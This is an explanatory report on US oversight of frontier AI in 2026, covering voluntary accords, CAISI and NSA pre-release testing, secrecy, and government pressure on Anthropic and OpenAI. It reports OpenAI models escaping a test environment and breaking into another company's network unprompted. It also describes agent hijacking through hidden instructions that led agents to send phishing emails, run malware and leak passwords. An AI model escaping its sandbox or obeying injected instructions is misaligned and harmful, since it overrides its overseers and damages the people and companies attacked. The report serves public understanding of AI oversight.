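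King and Lenox blamed the lack of explicit penalties, which let companies benefit from the program's reputation without meeting its requirements. In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that joining the program had raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants whose owners had not joined. The trade association eventually began to require outside certification.

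The EPA's own voluntary program, 33/50, looked much more successful. In 1991 the agency asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined, and national releases had fallen by half by 1994, a year ahead of schedule.

It is less clear how much of the reduction was due to the program. The total was measured from 1988, so it included cuts that companies had made before the program existed. Companies also had to phase out two of the 17 chemicals anyway under the Clean Air Act, because they damaged the ozone layer. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon found in 1999 that joining had significantly reduced chemical companies' releases. In 2006 Gamper-Rabindran excluded the two ozone-damaging chemicals, weighted emissions by their harm to health, and found no reduction in several important industries. Martina Vidovic and Neha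 Khanna's 2007 study attributed the decline to a trend that had begun earlier. In 2012 Xiang Bi and Madhu Khanna reported that the program had worked even with those two chemicals excluded.

The evidence that 33/50 worked is mixed, but it is stronger than the evidence for Responsible Care. The EPA asked for a specific reduction by a specific date, and anyone could look up the results. Khanna and Damon found that companies joined partly for public recognition and partly to avoid the costs of future regulation. Responsible Care asked companies to manage themselves well, which is harder to measure, so companies can more easily claim they have done it. Public data did not make Responsible Care effective, so measurement probably helps most when someone is prepared to act on the results.

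### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

The September 2026 accord looks more like Responsible Care than 33/50, because it calls for controls and committees but sets no target for results. It also has no rule for expelling a company that ignores its promises. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programs in a 2003 study, and their results suggested that a program may need a credible threat of expulsion to avoid attracting the worst performers.

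In AI, the companies that signed first do not seem to have been the worst performers. Those that made the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69% in the study by Wang and colleagues, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. This is mildly encouraging, although the first group may have scored higher only because it publishes more. There are also only six signatories to monitor this time, all well known.

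Above all, AI lacks an equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory. A factory pollutes every day, so a year of data shows whether it is improving. The AI disasters that governments fear most are rare or have never happened, and a careless developer could go years without one. Researchers would need to measure warning signs instead, such as how often a standard set of attacks gets past a model's safeguards, or how often a model breaks out of a test environment. All developers would have to count these in the same way, whether or not they had signed any commitments. Even then, it would be hard to estimate the effect of the commitments, because nearly every leading American developer has signed, which leaves almost no others for comparison.

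State laws provide a small part of the information needed to check whether companies keep their commitments. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York requires it within 72 hours, according to the Future of Life Institute. But under both laws, a theft of model weights counts only if it causes death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could steal a frontier model without the theft having to be reported, so these laws would provide little evidence about whether companies keep their promise to secure model weights, the one on which they scored worst.

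California law also allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer violates its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A million dollars is a small sum for these companies, but a company found to have broken its word could also lose customers. The law also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a company that writes "we may consider pausing" is much harder to fine than one that writes "we will pause." Several had moved toward the weaker wording before the law took effect.

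## How does the US government test models before release?

The US government has two arrangements for testing AI models before release, both voluntary for developers. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, has agreements with the leading developers, and Executive Order 14409 created a second process under the National Security Agency (NSA) in June 2026. Government testers with access to a model can directly test whether it can, for example, break into a computer, while scorecards of AI companies depend on what the companies publish. The government now publishes little about either arrangement.

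### What developers give CAISI

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements with CAISI in 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave the government access to the companies' major new models before and after release but did not provide for public reporting of the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased. The count includes tests done after release, so it does not show how often the government tests a model before release.

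Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, because a refusal can hide what a model is able to do. The safeguards are training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests and separate programs that screen questions and answers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that Chinese model with several American ones. When testers measured what Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do, they turned off the screening programs but left the trained refusals in place. The scores may therefore understate what the models could do for someone who stole the weights and trained the refusals away.

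The tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Hacking is the easiest of these to measure, since an attack program either works or doesn't. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a flawed version and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. Testers check for 16 signs of success, from crashing the program to making it run any code the attacker chooses. Mythos Preview achieved 57% of them, GPT-5.5 41%, Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%.

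Biological risk is harder to test, because nobody can responsibly follow a model's instructions for making a pathogen to find out whether they work. CAISI asks the model a private set of sensitive questions and records whether it answers and in how much detail. CAISI does not grade accuracy, so a model that gives detailed but useless instructions would look as dangerous as one that gives correct ones. The GLM-5.2 report does not test whether the model helps with chemical weapons.

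CAISI gives developers feedback, and specialists from other agencies can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. Some of the testing can take place in classified facilities. No one is required to act on the results, so a developer could still release a model after learning from CAISI that it could help shut down a power grid.

In late 2024, the American and British institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since then, CAISI's best-known public evaluations have been of Chinese models, whose weights it can download without needing permission.

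### The 2025 study of DeepSeek

CAISI published its evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on September 30, 2025. Trump's AI Action Plan had required the center to study Chinese frontier models, including their security flaws and censorship. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the testers compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies.

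This table shows the percentage of tasks that four of the models solved on eight of the performance tests. The scores come from a later NIST report, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | Hacking | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
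| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in many languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the study showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind." That is a fair description of the hacking results, where GPT-5 solved nearly twice as many tasks as DeepSeek's V3.1, but it is much less fair elsewhere. V3.1 scored within about a point of the best American model on general knowledge. It beat Opus 4 on three of the eight tests and gpt-oss, the only American model in the table with downloadable weights, on six.

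The testers also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5-mini.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to obey these instructions than agents running on the leading American models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and leaked users' passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

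CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. As with the hijacking result, NIST's summary gives a ratio without the underlying rates. The rates matter because an agent 12 times as likely as a rival to obey hidden instructions could do so 60% of the time or 1.2% of the time.

These comparisons are useful to a company choosing a model. They are less useful for judging how much a deliberate attacker could do, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. CAISI made this point about GLM-5.2 and treated the model's jailbreak results as a lower bound on misuse. CAISI also ran the model on its own servers and warned that results might differ on Z.ai's service.

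The center's methods have since improved. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, combines results from many benchmarks with a technique that psychologists developed for scoring exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The software finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale where every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. On a task where V4 Pro had a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

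By this measure V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, compared with about two months on the tests DeepSeek chose. CAISI's figure deserves more trust because it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them used tasks that were not public. The same evaluation also reversed the earlier finding on cost, as V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI published this even though Lutnick had used the first study to promote American AI, which is good evidence that its testers reported what they found.

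### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Less than two weeks before he signed this order, Trump declined to sign a very similar one because he was concerned that it would stifle innovation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer released it to others. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows 30 days and adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials the lead agencies must consult.

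The order's text in the Federal Register sets out the process in four steps:

1. The Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian federal networks, "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for "advanced cyber capabilities." They also decide how capable a model has to be to count as a covered frontier model.
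2. The NSA's director determines whether a particular model passes the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. A developer can ask for this determination while the model is still under development.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with trusted partners outside the government. Access is subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, among other things.
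4. The developer and the government choose those trusted partners together. The partners get early access to "strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure."

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could give the government access for only a weekend and still comply with the order. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order does not specify what officials can do if they find something alarming, and its clause ruling out mandatory licensing means they cannot use this process to forbid a release.

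The third and fourth steps give defenders a head start. If a new model can find thousands of software flaws, a bank or a power company will want to find its own before criminals get the same model. Davis Wright Tremaine compares the arrangement to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic first gave Mythos to a small group of companies to look for and fix flaws. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered models where appropriate, and it creates a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate how flaws are found and patches distributed.

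The order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a company that is left out has no published rule to cite if it complains. Early access is worth money to a security company because customers would prefer a supplier that has used the newest model for a month. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that partners may have to disclose sensitive information and agree to continue working with the government.

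Developers face similar uncertainty. Wilson Sonsini notes that the order sets no deadline for the government's answers and that developers have little ability to challenge a designation. The firm also calls a covered model "a strong candidate" for export controls. A developer that volunteers a model for testing could therefore help the government build a case for restricting that model, a concern made plausible by Commerce's June letter to Anthropic. This gives companies a reason to wait, although the order was meant to encourage them to come forward early.

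The Congressional Research Service identified other weaknesses. The system will miss models if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. The order provides no new money and does not make clear which organizations will do the technical work. CAISI has more experience testing unreleased models than most of the agencies involved, but the NSA's director is not required to consult Commerce about a designation.

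### The unpublished framework

The lead agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework through which developers would take part. On August 3, a White House official said the framework was complete but would not describe its contents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to The Next Web. On August 4, officials went over the framework with several large technology companies, Forlini (2026) reported. Fortune (2026) reported that those companies agreed to the arrangement, and that the public and much of the industry still did not know who was on the list of trusted partners.

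Only participating companies will get the framework's details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order requires secrecy for the benchmark but not for the framework. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) acknowledged this but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

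Some details of the unpublished framework have leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art." "National security risks" could be broader than the cyber capabilities named in the order, but without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA will also consider biological weapons.

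The framework leaves out open-weight models, a strange choice, since nobody can recall published weights if testers later find a dangerous ability. The exclusion may do little harm for now, because the best American open-weight model is about six months behind the frontier and might not meet the threshold. It would matter a great deal if an American company published the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos.

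*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still secret in September. Twenty-eight organizations wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to publish it, in a letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that usually opposes regulation. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts, but argued that Congress needed to see the framework to legislate, and that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench those companies.

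The concern about competition is reasonable, because a small developer that expects to reach the frontier next year cannot plan for a review if it has never seen the rules, while OpenAI can. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. That is consistent with excluding their models, but it also gave them little chance to object.

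In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. This goes further than the order's text, since a developer can legally release a model without taking part. It better describes how the arrangement might feel to a company that has just seen the government take a rival's models offline. Conner also asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which would especially affect Britain's testers.

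### Money, leadership and independence

CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about a twelfth of the budget of BIS's enforcement unit. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put that at about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, because it included half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Britain's institute has almost six times as much money by that count, and it has more than three times the staff.

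Congress has considered modest funding increases. One bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its duties into law, which would make the agency harder for an administration to abolish. Some House members wanted more, but a procedural rule kept them from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling. A separate discussion draft would authorize $100 million.

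The center has respected researchers, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. But it has struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as director. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director, and the center still had no permanent leader in November.

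In June, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while they put Executive Order 14409 into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal linked the instruction to worries that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

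It also described a rivalry over who should do the testing. The order was a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials complained that it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The NSA is better placed to judge models' hacking abilities, but it has no obvious advantage in biology, so a weaker CAISI could leave the government with less expertise there. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross asking him to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish its research where possible. Budd (2026) argued that, through its reports, CAISI helps outside researchers and warns businesses about flaws in Chinese models.

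CAISI still published some reports after June. Its GLM-5.2 report is dated July 8 but gives a share value from July 17, so it must have come out later. That month CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute also released a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Both models had open weights, so the reports revealed nothing that a developer had shared in confidence. In November the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research.

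Even the reports on Chinese models became narrower. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on propaganda or censorship, although the AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study both. In an August letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked why CAISI had stopped publishing this information. Findings about Chinese censorship are not American security secrets, so fear of helping attackers cannot explain the omission. The administration may have wanted to avoid irritating Beijing during a trade truce, or the testers may have given priority to hacking.

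CAISI's findings also seem to have limited influence inside the government. Transformer reports that CAISI tested Anthropic's model days before Commerce took it offline in June, but the results apparently had little effect on the decision.

Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the center would lose independence and that officials there could change or suppress its findings to please AI companies. Others thought that being closer to Trump might bring the center more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the request.

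CAISI is part of the executive branch, so its leaders answer to the president in any case. But an informal arrangement leaves no public record of who can edit or delay a report. Suppose CAISI's testers found a serious flaw in a model from a company whose chief executive was close to the president, and no warning followed. An outsider could not tell whether the testers had changed their minds or someone at the White House had overruled them.

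### How much needs to be secret?

The government has good reasons to keep some of this work secret. A report that explained how testers had defeated a model's safeguards would help criminals do the same. Publishing a benchmark's questions would let developers train their models on them. The NSA may also compare a model with the agency's own hacking methods that foreign governments don't know about.

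But these reasons for secrecy apply only to questions, techniques and some results. A foreign spy would gain little from learning how quickly the NSA must answer a developer, or what a hospital has to do to become a trusted partner. CAISI has already made one test partly public, its software engineering benchmark PortBench. It keeps the tasks private but describes what the benchmark measures and publishes the scores.

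The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on a different problem: the NSA's director helps set the standard for a covered model and then decides which models meet it. No outsider has both the access and the expertise to catch a mistake, and the most serious mistakes are the least likely to surface. If the threshold were too high, a dangerous model would skip the review and its developer would have no reason to object, whereas developers would complain about unnecessary reviews if it were too low.

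The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both defends networks and breaks into them. It reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling the company. Hackers stole and published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, and others used it in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. An agency with 30 days' access to a model that finds unknown flaws will sometimes be tempted to keep a flaw secret for its own use. Sensitive details about models could also be stolen, as the tool was. The Congressional Research Service points out that collecting these details in federal systems makes those systems a target.

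The Federation of American Scientists proposes having federally funded research centers, which are nonprofits that work mainly for the government, assess the evaluations. Federal agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a center run by MITRE. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Under the September 2026 accord, by contrast, developers choose and pay their own auditors.

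This would be a real improvement, but the centers would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already pays for much of their work. A center might hesitate to tell an important customer that the customer's threshold was wrong. The assessors would also need time with the model, and 30 days is already short for testing such a complicated system. Having them review the benchmark once or twice a year, instead of reviewing every model, would avoid most of the delay.

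The Federation's second proposal would be easier to adopt. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. A regional power company could then find out whether it qualified for early access without the NSA having to reveal any test questions.

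## What can the US government do when a company does not cooperate?

A developer that refuses to show an unreleased model to the NSA breaks no law, so whether companies take part in the voluntary system depends on what they expect to happen if they refuse. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. He was evidently referring to the June export letter that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline.

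That letter is an odd warning to companies that refuse to cooperate because, according to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had given the government a preview of the model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone, S&P Global reported.

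### When does a threat make a company cooperate?

Economists have worked on this problem in environmental policy. In a 1998 paper, Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modeled a regulator that offers a polluter a voluntary agreement, with the possibility of a law if the polluter declines. In a simplified version, the company cooperates if:

c ≤ p × L

A company will cooperate if that costs less than its expected loss from refusing, which is the chance that the government acts against it multiplied by what it would then lose. If the loss would be $1 billion and the chance is 30%, the company will spend up to $300 million on cooperating. If it thinks the government is bluffing, it will spend very little.

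This assumes that the government leaves cooperative companies alone. Suppose there is also a chance q that it acts against a company that cooperates. The condition then becomes:

c ≤ (p − q) × L

If q is 20%, the same company will spend only $100 million, even though it has just as much to fear from refusing. The strategist Thomas Schelling made a similar point about military threats in 1966. "One more step and I shoot" deters people only if they believe stopping will keep them safe.

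Kessler's remark raised p, but the June letter probably also raised q, because it affected a company that had shown officials its model. It is hard to say which effect was larger, and other developers may have drawn different lessons depending on whose account of the dispute they believed.

When an AI company does not cooperate, the government has to rely on powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. These powers differ in what they let the government do about a model that the company is selling in the United States.

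| Lever | What the government can do | Can it keep a model from American users? |
|---|---|---|
| Export license requirement | Restrict foreign access | Not directly, though Anthropic shut Fable off for everyone |
| Supply chain risk designation | Exclude a supplier from military systems | No |
| Defense Production Act | Put the government's orders first | No, it is for obtaining products |
| Emergency sanctions law | Block dealings with a foreign interest | Generally no |
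| Federal Trade Commission | Demand records and seek an order against deceptive or unfair practices | Possibly, after a long case |
| Informal request | Ask | Only if the company agrees |

### Contracts and the "supply chain risk" designation

The government's simplest option is to stop buying from the company. Nobody disputes that the Pentagon may choose another AI supplier, but in early 2026 it took much stronger action against Anthropic.

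The dispute began with a contract worth up to $200 million between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Its terms banned the use of Anthropic's Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 officials demanded that the company allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

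Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic told a court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That is potentially many times the value of the Pentagon agreement.

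Hegseth relied on two laws, which is why Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems because of the risk that an adversary will sabotage them. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, described it as rarely used and contrasted it with the ordinary procurement channels the Pentagon could have used to end its relationship with Anthropic.

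On August 27 the California court ruled for Anthropic on the section 3252 designation. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and the evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Officials still claimed that they could not trust the company, based largely on its public criticism. The court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process. It also found that section 3252 gave Hegseth no power to order a general boycott by military contractors.

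On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under section 4713 by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "had ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in its systems as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). In April, the same court had refused to suspend the exclusion while the case was pending. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

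The two rulings can coexist because they concern different laws. For now, the Pentagon has a legal basis for keeping Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but a court has ruled against the wider boycott. That could change too. Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief that an earlier, preliminary ruling in the California case went to another appeals court in April.

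At the hearing in Washington, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply not buy a model that didn't meet its needs (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). This argument is persuasive for direct purchases but less so for subcontractors, since a Pentagon that stopped buying Claude directly could still receive it inside another company's software. In a brief supporting Anthropic, TechNet (2026) and other trade groups objected to the use of national security findings as a pretext in contract disputes. After the ruling, CCIA, one of those groups, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now had less certainty about what makes a supplier a risk.

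One weakness of the designation as a way of overseeing dangerous models is that it leaves the model on sale to everyone except the customer that considers it dangerous. In this case, the government was also punishing a company for keeping safety restrictions. The threat would have been no more or less effective if officials had been demanding stricter restrictions.

The government undermined its own threat by continuing to seek and use Anthropic's products. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the four-page memo justifying the designation, emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the day after Hegseth signed it. "I think we are very close here," he wrote about their contract talks. By April, the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model, according to news reports cited by the California court. Michael is now building the system through which AI companies are supposed to warn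 the government early about hacks and breaches, and his role in the designation may make Anthropic cautious about what it reports.

### Emergency economic powers

The Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defense and fill them before others. Biden used the law to make developers report on large training runs. Hegseth threatened to go further by using it to change the terms on which a company sold its product.

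It is unclear whether that would have been legal. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can generally reject a priority order from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were such terms. But the restrictions existed only in the contract, so Anthropic could have complied without building a new model. Hegseth never acted on the threat, so its legality was not tested. The California court thought the threat hurt his case, since a company cannot easily be both essential to national security and a danger to it.

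The president can also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Its clearest use in AI has been the Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025, which restrict American investment in Chinese companies. The law lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, so it is poorly suited for use against an American developer that sells a model to Americans and won't let the NSA test it first.

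### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a purely domestic company. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the commission can demand documents and testimony to investigate them. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. It reportedly asked for records of safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios.

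These demands can fill some gaps in public scorecards of AI companies. They could also give a voluntary commitment some legal force. If a developer tells customers that it tests every model for dangerous abilities and then skips the tests, the FTC could argue that it deceived them. A vaguer promise would be harder to enforce.

The FTC works slowly, however, and usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It has to obtain an order first, and can fine the company only if it violates that order. Facebook agreed to an order on privacy in 2012 and paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for breaking it. If a company fights a subpoena, the commission needs a court to enforce it. A developer that uses a dangerous model only in its own laboratory may also not have deceived or injured any consumer.

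FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that is asking the same companies for voluntary cooperation. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. Ferguson's two jobs may make companies more eager to please the task force, but also give them a reason to have a lawyer approve every answer.

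### A request to limit GPT-5.6

Officials often don't need a formal power if a company will do what they ask. HSF Kramer, citing Politico, reported that in late June 2026, with Fable still offline, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a small group of approved organizations, while officials looked into security concerns. OpenAI limited public access on June 26, according to a letter from five senators published by Senator Gillibrand's office. Commerce let some organizations use Mythos 5 again the same day.

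The simple theory predicts this outcome. A staggered launch costs some sales, but OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose its best product worldwide, so the government did not have to state the threat. But OpenAI might have agreed even without the Fable order, because it had its own reasons to avoid releasing a model that criminals could use. Nobody has published evidence of what it would have done.

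The government treated the two companies very differently, although their models had broadly similar hacking abilities. It issued Anthropic a legal order, backed by criminal penalties, that took away a product people were already using. With OpenAI, it made a request before launch, and customers lost only early access to a new product.

Timing explains part of the difference, since delaying a product is much easier than withdrawing one. The explanation for the rest depends on whose account of the Fable dispute is right. If Anthropic refused to fix the model, the government punished a refusal and rewarded an agreement, as a regulator following the theory should. If the company had only hours to respond, the difference looks arbitrary.

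Rozenshtein reported that Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. His reaction makes the second reading, that Commerce was retaliating against Anthropic, harder to dismiss. Hegseth did not issue the order, so his reaction does not prove retaliation, but it shows why people might suspect it when an order has no published standard.

In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network without being instructed to. The senators' letter describes the incident but mentions no government order in response. An escaped model that attacks a real company seems at least as serious as a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. Officials may have had a good reason for responding differently, perhaps that OpenAI's incident happened during an internal evaluation, but they have not published one.

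### The NSA and cryptography research

The second request concerned research rather than a product. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages, among other things. The discussions had gone on privately since the summer.

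*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a December 3 New York Times story that the NSA had asked the two companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. VandeHei also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The two sides may be describing the same conversation, since an official could see confining research to a small team as a security precaution, while everyone left off the team could see it as a pause.

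No general law lets the NSA order a private laboratory to stop doing mathematics. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the government to keep an invention secret, but it works through patent applications, and a laboratory doesn't have to file one. Export law might restrict sending some findings to foreigners, but it would not stop American researchers from doing the research.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own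 systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

In public, at least, the companies accepted the government's case for secrecy but rejected its case for stopping the research. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security, and that they would not publish their methods, but they announced no pause. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that other technology companies and independent experts also argued that controls on research would hurt national security.

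Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, cited the September accord when he asked companies to cooperate. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), he said it was critical that the companies act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord." The accord does not require companies to report discoveries or stop research when asked. Its promises are vague enough that an official can read them more broadly than a company does.

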